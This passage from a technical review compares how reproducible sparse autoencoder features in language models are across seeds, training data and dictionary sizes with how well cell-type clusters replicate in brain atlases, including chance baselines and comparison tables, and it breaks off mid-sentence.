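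Their main evidence is that some SAEs already agree well. They first tested this on artificial data made by combining up to three of 16 known directions at a time. TopK SAEs with 16 features recovered these directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. This was an easy case because the SAE had exactly as many features as there were directions, and $k$ was also set correctly. Agreement between runs was lower when the dictionary was too large or too small.

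In the best TopK SAEs for language models, matched features from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 for Pythia-160M and 0.79 for Gemma 2 2B. The Pythia SAEs had 16,384 features and were trained on residual-stream activations from 500 million tokens.

The average cosine of 0.82 measures how similar the matched features were, not what share of features matched. Song and colleagues also sorted the matched pairs from two of their Pythia SAEs by cosine, and 13,640 of the 16,383 pairs (83 per cent) were above 0.58. The share above 0.7 can't have been higher than that, and could easily have been close to the 75 per cent that Gerasimov and colleagues found with dictionaries of the same size. About one feature in six had no partner even at 0.58, so these supposedly optimistic results also include a sizeable group of features that did not replicate.

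Matched pairs with high cosines seemed to have similar meanings. Song and colleagues took 20 pairs from each of five cosine ranges and had a language model rate the similarity of the two descriptions in each pair from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with cosines above 0.58, 4.1 for those between 0.34 and 0.58, and 1.7 for those near 0.1. There were exceptions, such as a pair in the 0.34 to 0.58 range that scored 9 because both features responded to the word "yellow".

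Agreement also rose with how often a feature was active. Features active on roughly two or fewer tokens per million had an average matched cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for those active on more than about 27,000 per million. The second group contained only 33 features, but the average rose steadily between these two extremes. Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern. The most active features in their base SAE appeared in all eight other runs, and the least active appeared in none. But many of the unshared features were active more often than the average fully shared feature, so frequent activity does not guarantee that a feature will reappear.

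The figures of 0.82 and 0.79 are also the highest that Song and colleagues found after trying several sparsity settings for each type of SAE. On Pythia, the TopK SAE with the highest agreement had 20 active features per token, the smallest number they tried. A researcher who chose the setting for reconstruction quality would probably use more active features and get lower agreement. The results show that good agreement is possible, but they don't show that Paulo and Belrose trained their SAEs badly.

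In the published version of the paper, Song and colleagues recommend that researchers report consistency as a standard measure alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

### Stability by SAE type

The type of SAE can affect agreement across seeds as much as the model does. Gerasimov and colleagues trained several SAE types on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 features. One type, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single dictionary to reconstruct activations with several numbers of active features.

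| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
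| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable features, and about four-fifths of their features were stable, but their reconstruction was worse. With about the same number of active features, the ReLU SAE left 16.7 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8 per cent for the TopK SAE.

Worse reconstruction explains at most part of the better stability. The ReLU SAE with 91 active features and the TopK SAE with 32 explained nearly the same variance, yet the ReLU SAE had far fewer unstable features. However, it used almost three times as many active features, which makes each activation harder to interpret. JumpReLU offered a better compromise. With 93 active features, it matched the explained variance of a TopK SAE with 80 and had less than a third as many unstable features.

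Two other studies also found better agreement with ReLU. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs and Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, shared more features than TopK SAEs. They mention earlier work in which smaller ReLU dictionaries shared more than 90 per cent of their features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports strict agreement of 47 per cent for ReLU and 29 per cent for BatchTopK on Gemma 2, although the SAEs it compares were trained on different amounts of data.

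Song and colleagues got the opposite ranking. These are the average matched cosines for the best version of each type:

| SAE type | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Dead features, which are never or almost never active, explain at least part of the reversal. A dead feature gets little or no training, so its decoder direction stays close to its random starting point and is unlikely to match any feature in another run. Song and colleagues found many more dead features in their ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs for Pythia than in their TopK SAEs. Their measure averages over the whole dictionary, so each dead feature lowers the score. Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that trains dead features. Only 0.3 per cent of the features in their ReLU SAEs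 were unstable, so hardly any can have been dead.

The strength of the L1 penalty may also have affected consistency. On Pythia, the most consistent ReLU SAE had the strongest penalty that Song and colleagues tried, so an even stronger one might have done better. JumpReLU scored 0.49 on Pythia but 0.74 on Gemma, so ranking SAE types from a single model is unreliable. The evidence favours ReLU when nearly all of its features are in use, but a ReLU SAE with many dead features can easily look worse than a TopK SAE.

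Training choices can greatly change how many features SAEs of the same type share. In Jedryszek and Crook's experiment on Pythia-70M, ordinary TopK SAEs shared fewer than 2 per cent of features under the strict rule, compared with 42 per cent in Paulo and Belrose's experiment on a related model. Too little training is one possible cause of the lower figure. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when computing power is limited, an SAE's reconstruction can appear to have stopped improving while its decoder directions match those of another run hardly better than random directions do.

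When Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights, the shared fraction rose to about 35 per cent of the live features, but about 90 per cent of the dictionary was left dead. With 40 active features per token, about 1,700 of the 16,384 features were still live, and roughly 600 of those would be shared. Without the penalty, a share of under 2 per cent would be at most about 330 features. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the percentage, and the researchers suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would have given similar results.

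Gerasimov and colleagues tried to improve stability without changing the type of SAE. They pooled the features from several TopK runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 features that reappeared most often. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and did about as well on four standard tests. A dictionary built from the features that reappeared least often did worse than one trained from random weights for the same amount of time.

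The pooled dictionary combines high stability with good reconstruction, but producing it requires training several SAEs. The brief training also moved some of its features towards directions that appear less often in other runs, which suggests that these less stable directions still help reconstruction.

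## Comparing like with like: reruns of clustering and dictionaries from different data

French and colleagues compared cell atlases built from different data, whereas Paulo and Belrose changed the random seed used to train SAEs. A fair comparison of the two fields therefore also needs studies that recluster the same cells with a new seed and studies that train SAEs on different data. Researchers have done some of each, mostly in the last two years.

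### Clustering the same cells again

A standard analysis involves random choices in the clustering algorithm and, with large datasets, in the approximate search for each cell's nearest neighbours that comes before it. In *The impact of package selection and versioning on single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, Rich, Moses and colleagues (2024) varied the seed of one step at a time on a dataset of about 10,000 human blood cells.

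They compared the resulting clusters with the adjusted Rand index (ARI). The plain Rand index (RI) is the share of all pairs of cells that two runs treat alike, either by putting both cells in one cluster or by separating them. Random labels would also agree on many pairs, so the adjusted version subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{\mathrm{RI} - \mathrm{RI}_{\text{expected}}}{\mathrm{RI}_{\text{max}} - \mathrm{RI}_{\text{expected}}}$$

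Identical clusterings score 1, and random labels score about 0.

Two runs of Louvain, a close relative of Leiden, had an ARI of 0.96 when only the seed changed. Changing the software lowered agreement more. The versions of Louvain in Seurat and Scanpy, the two most popular analysis packages, had an ARI of only 0.85 on identical input. When each package ran the whole analysis with its default settings, the ARI fell to 0.53. Leiden gave identical results in both packages when the inputs and settings were the same.

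Rich and colleagues also measured how much the results changed when they deleted part of the data. Over the whole analysis, switching packages changed the results about as much as keeping less than 5 per cent of the RNA reads, or less than 20 per cent of the cells.

Other reruns have been less stable. *scCCVGBen for benchmarking of single-cell representation learning* (2026) reports an experiment with 45 combinations of dataset and analysis method. For each one, the researchers ran Leiden five times on the same reduced data at the same resolution. The median ARI was 0.81, and the middle half of the combinations fell between 0.75 and 0.87. The data and methods differ from those of Rich and colleagues, so the lower figure doesn't show that Leiden is less stable than Louvain.

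Agreement between reruns also depends on the clustering resolution. *Benchmarking computational methods for single-cell chromatin data analysis* (2024) covers cells grouped by which stretches of their DNA are open. At a given resolution, five Leiden seeds usually produced the same number of clusters, but not always. In simple datasets, which contain only a few distinct groups, raising the resolution tended to make the runs disagree more because the extra divisions cut through those groups at random.

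Poor data have a similar effect. Sequencing often misses RNA that is present in a cell, which leaves a false zero in the table of counts. *The impact of dropouts in scRNAseq dense neighborhood analysis* (2025) added more and more false zeros and compared the new clusters with those from the intact data. Agreement fell steadily for both Leiden and Louvain clustering, and on some datasets it ended no higher than for random labels.

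An average over all cells can hide where reruns disagree. In *Scalable localization of clustering instability for spatial transcriptomics*, Wu, Nguyen and Molloy (2026) reran seven clustering methods with new seeds on 18 samples of tissue, in which each measured spot has a known position, and scored how much each spot's cluster varied. Different methods tended to be unstable in the same parts of a slice, which suggests that the tissue or the measurements cause part of the instability. Because of this instability, the lists of genes that distinguish one cluster from another also changed with the seed.

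### Looking for a stable number of clusters

The tool scICE reruns clustering to help analysts decide how many clusters to report. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it for Seurat in *scICER*. Their software runs Leiden many times for each candidate number of clusters and measures how similarly the runs group each cell. It then computes an inconsistency coefficient, which is 1 divided by the average similarity. By default, the software counts a number of clusters as stable if the coefficient is at most 1.005, meaning an average similarity of at least 0.995.

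Yu and colleagues tested 48 real and simulated datasets, the largest with just over 12,000 cells, and looked for stable solutions with 2 to 20 clusters. The stable numbers of clusters depended on how they prepared the data and built the network of neighbouring cells. Even with the same input, the old and new versions of the tool agreed on the best number of clusters for 44 of the 48 datasets but on the full list of stable numbers for only 23.

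A stable solution can also be too coarse. In a mixture of known blood cells, six clusters were stable, but one combined different types of T cell. Yu and colleagues had to cluster that group again on its own to separate the types. In data from the human pancreas, a stable nine-cluster solution matched the main cell types well, but the clusters that captured the five rarest types consisted mostly of other cells.

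### Why a high ARI can hide lost clusters

None of these scores is the share of clusters that reappeared. The ARI counts pairs of cells, so large clusters dominate it. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 cells, with two clusters of 450 and ten clusters of 10. A second run finds the same two large clusters but regroups the other 100 cells into ten new clusters, each with one cell from each of the old small clusters. The ARI is 0.996, although only two of the 12 clusters reappeared. Counting matched clusters, as SAE researchers count matched features, would give 17 per cent.

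The ARIs of 0.81 and 0.96 therefore cannot be compared with the 42 per cent of features that Paulo and Belrose found in both of their SAEs for Pythia-160M. They are also weak evidence about taxonomies with thousands of clusters, because Yu and colleagues considered at most 20 clusters, while the whole-brain atlases have more than 5,000 each, many with fewer than a hundred cells. Finding out how many of those clusters would reappear with a new seed would require rerunning the clustering on the whole atlas and matching the clusters one by one.

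### Training SAEs on less data

In October 2026, Ghosh and colleagues reported a study of how much data an SAE needs, covering four types of SAE and three language models. They trained each reference SAE on 500 million activations, and the others on a random 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the activations the model produced while reading a stream of web text. They then matched each of the others with its reference.

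They used two criteria. Under the looser one, a feature has a counterpart if the encoder matching and the decoder matching both pair it with the same feature in the reference, however low the cosines are. The strict one is Paulo and Belrose's rule, which also requires both cosines to reach 0.7. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE type | Activations | Features with a counterpart | Strictly matched features |
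|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

The strict match rate rises steeply with more data, but even with a tenth of the reference data, fewer than half of the features match. BatchTopK SAEs for two other models had lower strict match rates, 18 per cent on Qwen3-8B and 15 per cent on Pythia-160M at 50 million activations. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 raised these rates to 49 and 38 per cent.

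Reconstruction quality does not reveal this mismatch, because two SAEs can perform almost equally well while sharing hardly any closely matched features. When Ghosh and colleagues put the reconstructions back into Gemma, BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million activations preserved its predictions almost as well as the references did, with an average difference of 0.007 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

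The looser figures are harder to interpret. Ghosh and colleagues describe a pair of counterparts with a moderate cosine in which one feature responds to medical words, such as those about cancer, and the other to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a high cosine, both features respond to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

The SAEs in this experiment also seem to have shared their starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues describe changing only the amount or selection of data within each comparison. In two of the three matched pairs they list, the feature has the same number in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). Feature numbers are arbitrary, so matched features from independent runs should almost never share one. With 16,384 features, the smaller of the two dictionary sizes in the study, the probability of two such coincidences in three pairs is about one in 90 million. Shared starting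 weights would explain the matches, because features with the same number would start out identical in both SAEs.

A shared start would raise both sets of figures, and the counterpart rate is especially sensitive to the starting weights. If each feature's encoder and decoder directions start out identical, as they often do, two untrained SAEs would have a counterpart rate of 100 per cent even with different seeds, because the encoder and decoder matchings would compare the same directions. Some of the 67 per cent at 5 million activations may therefore be left over from the start of training.

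The amount of training may have varied too. Ghosh and colleagues write that every run had the same number of training steps, but also that they used each selected activation only once. In batches of 2,048, 5 million activations would last about 2,400 steps, and the full 500 million would last about 244,000. If the small runs were that short, some of the improvement with more data comes from longer training.

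This experiment is more like clustering a tenth of one laboratory's cells than building an atlas in a second laboratory, because every SAE learned from the same kind of web text and the smaller samples were randomly selected from it.

### Training SAEs on other text

In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on several collections of text. They suspected that SAEs disagree across seeds partly because researchers train them on text that the language model handles badly. As an alternative, they had each language model generate the text for training its SAEs, starting from only the marker that opens a document.

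For each model and collection, they trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds, mostly on 100 million tokens, and matched them one-to-one. A feature counted as shared if its decoder cosine was at least 0.7. The Pile and FineWeb in this table are two large public collections, both made up largely or wholly of web text:

| Language model | The Pile | FineWeb | Model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54.1% | 52.1% | 52.6% |
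| Llama 3.2 1B | 57.8% | 57.9% | 55.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.9% | 42.3% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.2% | 22.5% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7% | 9.4% | 9.1% |

The choice of text changed the result by at most about four percentage points, while the choice of model changed it by almost fifty. Cho and colleagues also varied the layer, dictionary size and number of active features between models, so model size alone may not explain the decline. Each percentage comes from a single pair of SAEs, so a difference of one or two points is meaningless.

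Training dictionaries on the models' own text did not make them more stable than training on web text, as the researchers had hoped it would. It did give more stable results than training on collections of instructions paired with answers, which the Pythia models had not been specially trained on. For Pythia 2.8B, 29 per cent of features were shared after training on the model's own text, compared with 22 per cent for two of the instruction collections and 13 per cent for a third, FLAN. Training on text written by the smaller Pythia 1.4B gave 23 per cent. For Pythia 1.4B, only FLAN made much difference, lowering the share from 71 to 61 per cent.

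These experiments show how the training text affects rerun stability, but not whether an SAE trained on the Pile finds the same features as one trained on FineWeb, because both SAEs in each comparison learned from the same collection. Cho and colleagues have released their SAEs, so anyone could make that comparison. They used the same two seeds for every collection, however, so a fair test would have to compare SAEs with different seeds. Otherwise, shared starting weights could again inflate the agreement.

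*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that SAE training at three layers of GPT-2 was robust across two seeds, which controlled both the data and the starting weights. But all the samples came from the same text source, and Ghosh and colleagues' results show that two SAEs can perform alike without having the same features.

There is a theoretical reason to expect different text to produce different features. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived conditions that an ideal dictionary's features must satisfy on its training data. For example, no feature should be active only when some other feature is also active. Real SAEs met the conditions on their training data but violated them more as the test data became less like it. A dictionary close to ideal for one collection of text is therefore probably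 not ideal for a very different one, and training on the second would tend to change it.

### Comparing different language models

Researchers cannot match SAE features from different language models by cosine similarity, so *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, by Lan, Torr and colleagues, matches them by their activations. The researchers ran the same text through two models that divide it into the same tokens, then paired each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

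They then discarded many of the pairs, removing those whose features responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or other formatting, and those whose features had no keyword in common among their five most strongly activating tokens. For their main results, they also removed pairs in which several features had the same match.

With the remaining pairs, Lan and colleagues compared how the features are arranged in each model. One of their measures, representational similarity analysis, correlates the distances between features in one SAE with the distances between their partners in the other. The score rises if the feature for "king" lies near the one for "queen" in both models, even if the two models use completely different directions for them. The other measure finds combinations of coordinates in the two models that vary together across the paired features.

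The SAE features were arranged similarly in the middle layers of several pairs of models, including Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B. To check whether this was a coincidence, the researchers shuffled the feature pairs many times and recalculated the scores. They also found similar arrangements within groups of features on one subject, such as emotions.

This is evidence that different models organise related concepts in similar ways, but it does not show what share of their features two models have in common. The scores cover only the pairs that passed the filters, and removing the formatting pairs raised them considerably.

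### How many cell clusters would match by chance

A percentage of matches means little unless we know what percentage two unrelated inventories would produce by chance. French and colleagues found 2,009 reciprocal best matches between the Allen atlas's 5,322 clusters and the Broad atlas's 5,030. The following chance level is a new calculation, not from their study.

Imagine a table with a row for each of $n$ Allen clusters, a column for each of $m$ Broad clusters, and an independent random score in every cell. A pair is a reciprocal best match if its score is the highest in both its row and its column. Together, the row and column contain $n + m - 1$ scores, each equally likely to be the highest, so the probability for any one pair is $1/(n+m-1)$. There are $nm$ pairs, which gives an expected number of matches of

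$$\frac{nm}{n+m-1} = \frac{5{,}322 \times 5{,}030}{10{,}351} \approx 2{,}586$$

Pure noise would therefore produce more reciprocal matches than French and colleagues found. Noise would produce so many because MetaNeighbor by default averages the two directions into one score. The highest score in the table is then automatically a reciprocal match, and many other high scores are too. If each direction had its own independent random scores, the expected number of reciprocal matches would be one.

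This doesn't mean that the atlases agree less than chance, because real scores are not independent, and some clusters may score highly with many others. In the extreme case, one Allen cluster would be the best match for every Broad cluster, and there would be only one reciprocal pair. The correct chance level depends on how the scores are related, but the calculation shows that a count of 2,009 is weak evidence by itself. French and colleagues also tested each direction's scores separately, to get what they call a more independent set of matches, but their 2,009 pairs come from the averaged scores.

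The evidence for the pairs therefore comes mainly from the cells' locations in the brain. The main dissection region was the same for 80.8 per cent of the pairs, which would be very unlikely if pairs were drawn at random from the whole brain.

Chance matches between related clusters are harder to rule out. Suppose the two laboratories agreed on groups of 16 related clusters, roughly the average size of a subclass in the Allen atlas, but the scores within each group were random. The same formula gives about eight reciprocal matches per group, so about half of the clusters would still have a partner. Many of these pairs would also share a region, since related clusters often lie close together. Better evidence against this is that paired clusters lay closer together in the brain than second-best matches did, although those distances are not fully independent of the RNA data.

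### How many features would match by chance

For features, the calculation, which is also new, gives a very different result. GPT-2 and Pythia-160M both have 768-dimensional activations. The cosine between two random directions in that space is approximately normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.036. The highest of 16,384 such values is typically about four standard deviations above the mean, so a feature's best match in a random dictionary of that size would have a cosine of about 0.14.

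A threshold of 0.7 is more than 19 standard deviations above the mean chance cosine, so the expected number of matches between two random dictionaries is effectively zero. Adding the encoder condition can only lower it. Chance cosines are even smaller in models with longer activations. For Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 numbers per activation, the highest of 16,384 chance cosines would be about 0.08.

But random directions are a weak baseline. If a model's activations vary mostly along a few directions, two SAEs may both learn features near those directions without having found anything specific. The untrained copy of GPT-2 that Gerasimov and colleagues used is a better control. The calculation would also be invalid if the two SAEs shared starting weights, because their dictionaries would not be independent.

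### The figures side by side

The table puts the main results together. The chance levels for the atlases and for the cosine thresholds come from the calculations above.

| Study | What changed | Criterion | Measured over | Result | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich and colleagues | Louvain seed | ARI | All pairs of cells | 0.96 | 0 |
| *scCCVGBen* | Leiden seed | ARI | All pairs of cells | 0.81 (median) | 0 |
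| French and colleagues | Laboratory, mice, cells or nuclei, and analysis | Reciprocal best match | 5,322 Allen and 5,030 Broad clusters | 38% and 40% | 49% and 51% with independent scores |
| Paulo and Belrose | SAE starting weights | Same partner, both cosines at least 0.7 | All features in one SAE | 42% (Pythia), 30% (Llama) | About 0 |
| Cho and colleagues | SAE seed, within each text collection | One-to-one match, decoder cosine at least 0.7 | All features in one SAE | 9% to 71% | About 0 |
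| Ghosh and colleagues | 50 million or 500 million activations (Gemma, BatchTopK) | Same partner, both cosines at least 0.7 | All features in one SAE | 29% | About 0 with independent starts |
| Ghosh and colleagues | As above | Same partner, any cosine | All features in one SAE | 83% | Up to 100% for untrained SAEs |
| Lan and colleagues | Language model | Similar arrangement of features | Pairs left after filtering | Above chance in middle layers | Score for shuffled pairs |

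The 38 per cent of Allen clusters and the 30 per cent of Llama features in this table were measured under different conditions and by different criteria, so they don't show that cell clusters replicate slightly better. The atlases differ in nearly everything, whereas the SAEs differ only in their starting weights, so the test was much harder for the clusters. But their criterion was easier to meet. A reciprocal best match only has to beat the other candidates and can be poor in absolute terms, while a shared feature must reach a fixed level of similarity that random directions never reach.

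Changing the matching criterion within either field changes the result by more than the difference between 38 and 30 per cent. French and colleagues found that stricter thresholds cut the matched share of each atlas to about 12 per cent. When Ghosh and colleagues dropped the cosine thresholds, their figure rose from 29 to 83 per cent.

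## Replicability falls as the units get finer

Neuroscientists can divide the same brain cells into 30 clusters or 300, and interpretability researchers can train an SAE with 500 features or 500,000 on the same activations. In both fields, a second attempt tends to recover a smaller share of the units as the number of clusters or features rises. Finer clustering always divides the same cells into smaller groups, while a larger dictionary can also add features for patterns that a smaller one missed.

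### How many cell types the motor cortex has

For cells, the most direct evidence comes from the 2021 atlas of the mouse motor cortex. Yao and colleagues clustered each of its seven RNA datasets separately, compared the clusters using MetaNeighbor's one-versus-best score, and grouped clusters that were each other's best match. They found 70 such groups with a score above 0.7 across at least two datasets.

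Routine clustering replicated less well. The researchers ran three popular clustering packages on each dataset without tuning the software. They started with many small clusters and repeatedly merged the pair that most improved agreement between the packages. At every step, they counted how many clusters replicated across the datasets. Partitions into 30 or more clusters replicated less well than coarser ones.

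The atlas also gives two other totals, 116 and 56, which are easy to confuse with the 70:

| Total | Data | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Seven RNA datasets, clustered separately | Clusters that match across at least two datasets |
| 116 | The same seven datasets, clustered together | All cell types: 59 inhibitory, 31 excitatory and 26 non-neuronal |
| 56 | Eight datasets covering RNA, DNA methylation and open DNA, clustered together | Neuron types only |

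Only the 70 clusters were replicated independently. The 116 types come from pooled data, so the integration software may have created some of the agreement between datasets. Still, 86 of the 116 contained cells from all seven datasets, and the others were either extremely rare or non-neuronal types that many datasets had undersampled.

The 56 is best compared with 90, the number of neuronal types among the 116. Methylation and open DNA distinguish fewer types than RNA does (42 and 33 when each is analysed alone), so a lower total is unsurprising. The 56 also depends on how many rounds of division the researchers ran. One of their two integration methods divided the neurons into 10 groups, then 29, then 56, and they did not run a fourth round.

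MetaNeighbor scores for the jointly defined clusters also fell as the number of clusters increased. The median AUROC was above 0.8 for analyses with fewer than 50 clusters and around 0.7 for those with 50 to 120.

Yao and colleagues also tested how many clusters a single dataset can support. They clustered the cells using some of the genes. For the remaining genes, they calculated each cluster's average activity in one part of the cells and used it to predict activity in the other cells. The prediction error was lowest at an intermediate number of clusters, because too few clusters give crude averages and too many leave only a few cells in each average. However, the error changed little over a wide range of cluster numbers. The largest RNA datasets supported up to about 600 clusters. With labels from a joint analysis of eight datasets, the maximum was about 100, although the dataset used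 for that test had only about 6,300 cells.

A cluster can help with prediction without being replicable. If gene activity changes smoothly across a cell type, dividing the type into ten slices will give better predictions of the remaining genes than leaving it whole, but another laboratory has no reason to divide it in the same places. Yao and colleagues think some of their finest clusters are probably slices of this kind. They conclude that their data support a range of about 30 to 116 cell types rather than a single correct number.

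Fine clusters are harder to match partly because fewer genes distinguish them. *How many markers are needed to robustly determine a cell's type?* uses the same seven datasets to count the genes that are at least four times more active in a group than in its closest relatives. The median was 397 genes for the broad classes, 108 for subclasses and 35 for clusters. Only about half the clusters had a marker gene that was active in most of their cells but in few related cells.

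Some fine clusters were still very distinct. A rare type of interneuron with long-range connections had up to 43 of these strong markers, and chandelier cells had up to 20. Anatomists had identified both types before anyone sequenced them, and the long-range interneurons were also the best-matched group in the 2018 study by Crow and colleagues. A fine division can therefore replicate well if the cells it separates differ enough.

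### Dictionary size, active features and training time

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features across seeds, as did dictionaries with more active features per token. Longer training raised the shared fraction. They conclude that SAEs seem to diverge as scale increases.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives figures for SAEs of three sizes, each trained with two different seeds:

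| Dictionary size | Active features | Features matched across seeds | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The largest SAE also had twice as many active features, so dictionary size may not explain the whole drop. Very small dictionaries can be highly consistent. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained a 15-feature SAE five times and found that, on average, 14 of the 15 features had a counterpart in another run.

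Although the percentage of matched features fell, their number rose from 470 to 17,856. The number of unmatched features rose much faster, from 42 to 14,912. A researcher who wants as many repeatable features as possible might therefore still choose the large dictionary, but would need a second run to find out which features repeat.

The trend has exceptions. Gerasimov and colleagues increased dictionaries from 16,384 to 65,536 features at three layers in each of three models. The share of stable features fell in seven of the nine cases, though by less than two percentage points in two of them. It fell from 68 to 51 per cent at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, but rose from 42 to 63 per cent at layer 4 of Pythia-160M. Even where the share fell, the number of stable features more than doubled.

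Larger dictionaries may replicate less well partly because each feature has fewer examples to learn from. In a TopK SAE with $n$ features, $k$ of them active on each token, each feature is active on an average of $k/n$ of the tokens. Doubling the dictionary therefore halves the average number of examples per feature, unless the researcher also doubles the training data. Dividing a cell dataset into more clusters likewise leaves fewer cells in each. Yao and colleagues found that they could detect more clusters as the number of cells grew, though few new ones appeared beyond about 80,000 cells.

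More training data doesn't remove the effect of $k$. Raising $k$ lowered agreement both in Paulo and Belrose's experiment and in the TopK SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2, even though it gives each feature more examples.

### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary may replace a broad feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, this feature split into separate ones for letters, digits and encoded text.

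Training SAEs to use few active features can lead larger dictionaries to replace general features with features for specific combinations. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features can have one for each colour and shape, but it needs two active features to represent a blue square. An SAE with nine features can have one for each combination, so it needs only one active feature, but it no longer has a separate feature for "blue" or "square".

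Sometimes a broad feature survives in a larger dictionary but no longer responds to some of the words it covered. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from SAEs for a small story-writing model. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the closest counterpart did not respond to "Lily", which had its own feature. This is called feature absorption. Someone using the larger SAE to check whether the model treats "Lily" as a female name could easily get the wrong answer.

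### Whether any dictionary size is the right one

Leask and colleagues asked whether some dictionary size would give what they call canonical units, a set of features that is unique and complete, and in which no feature can be broken down further. They trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on layer 8 of GPT-2 and tested the last two requirements.

The researchers tested completeness with SAE stitching, the procedure behind the cosine threshold of 0.7. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Where the two SAEs overlapped, they instead swapped the smaller SAE's features for their counterparts from the larger one.

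Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10 per cent, which shows that its dictionary was incomplete. The same kind of test found missing features in larger SAEs.

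To test whether features can be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used an average of four to rebuild each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. They then gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the original feature from five options. The model was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

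The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features. This suggests that large dictionaries partly consist of combinations of features that smaller ones learn separately. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. An SAE is also trained to break any set of directions into shared parts, so finding some doesn't prove that the language model represents "Einstein" as a combination of them.

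The completeness result is stronger and holds even when different seeds produce similar features. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94 per cent of the features had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7. But high stability across reruns at one dictionary size doesn't mean that another size would produce the same set of features. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that suits the task.

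Some features recur across dictionary sizes. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* also matched the features of each SAE with those of every larger SAE in its collection. About 59 per cent of the features in the 512-feature dictionary had a counterpart in every larger dictionary, as did 73 per cent of those in the 4,096-feature dictionary. A subset of features may be closer to canonical than any complete dictionary.

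### Retrying a failed match at a coarser level

When clusters from two studies don't match, researchers can still report agreement on a broader group in the taxonomy and leave the finer boundaries open. For example, the motor cortex atlas has four clusters of a deep-layer neuron that sends long fibres out of the cortex, whereas earlier work had described three types. The four clusters can't be matched one-to-one with the three types, but both studies clearly found the broader group. Agreement at this level is a weaker result, because broad groups differ in more genes and are easier to match, but it is still useful.

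An ordinary SAE has no hierarchy, so when a feature has no match, there is no parent feature to compare instead. Barez and colleagues suggest that broad groups of features with related meanings may be more consistent across seeds than individual features. To test this, researchers would have to define the groups separately from the SAE's training, and the result would depend on how they defined them.

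Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, build some of this structure into training. The design by Bussmann and colleagues has 65,536 features in a fixed order and five nested dictionaries, consisting of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features. Each one must reconstruct the activation on its own. Leaving aside a term that keeps features from going unused, the loss is

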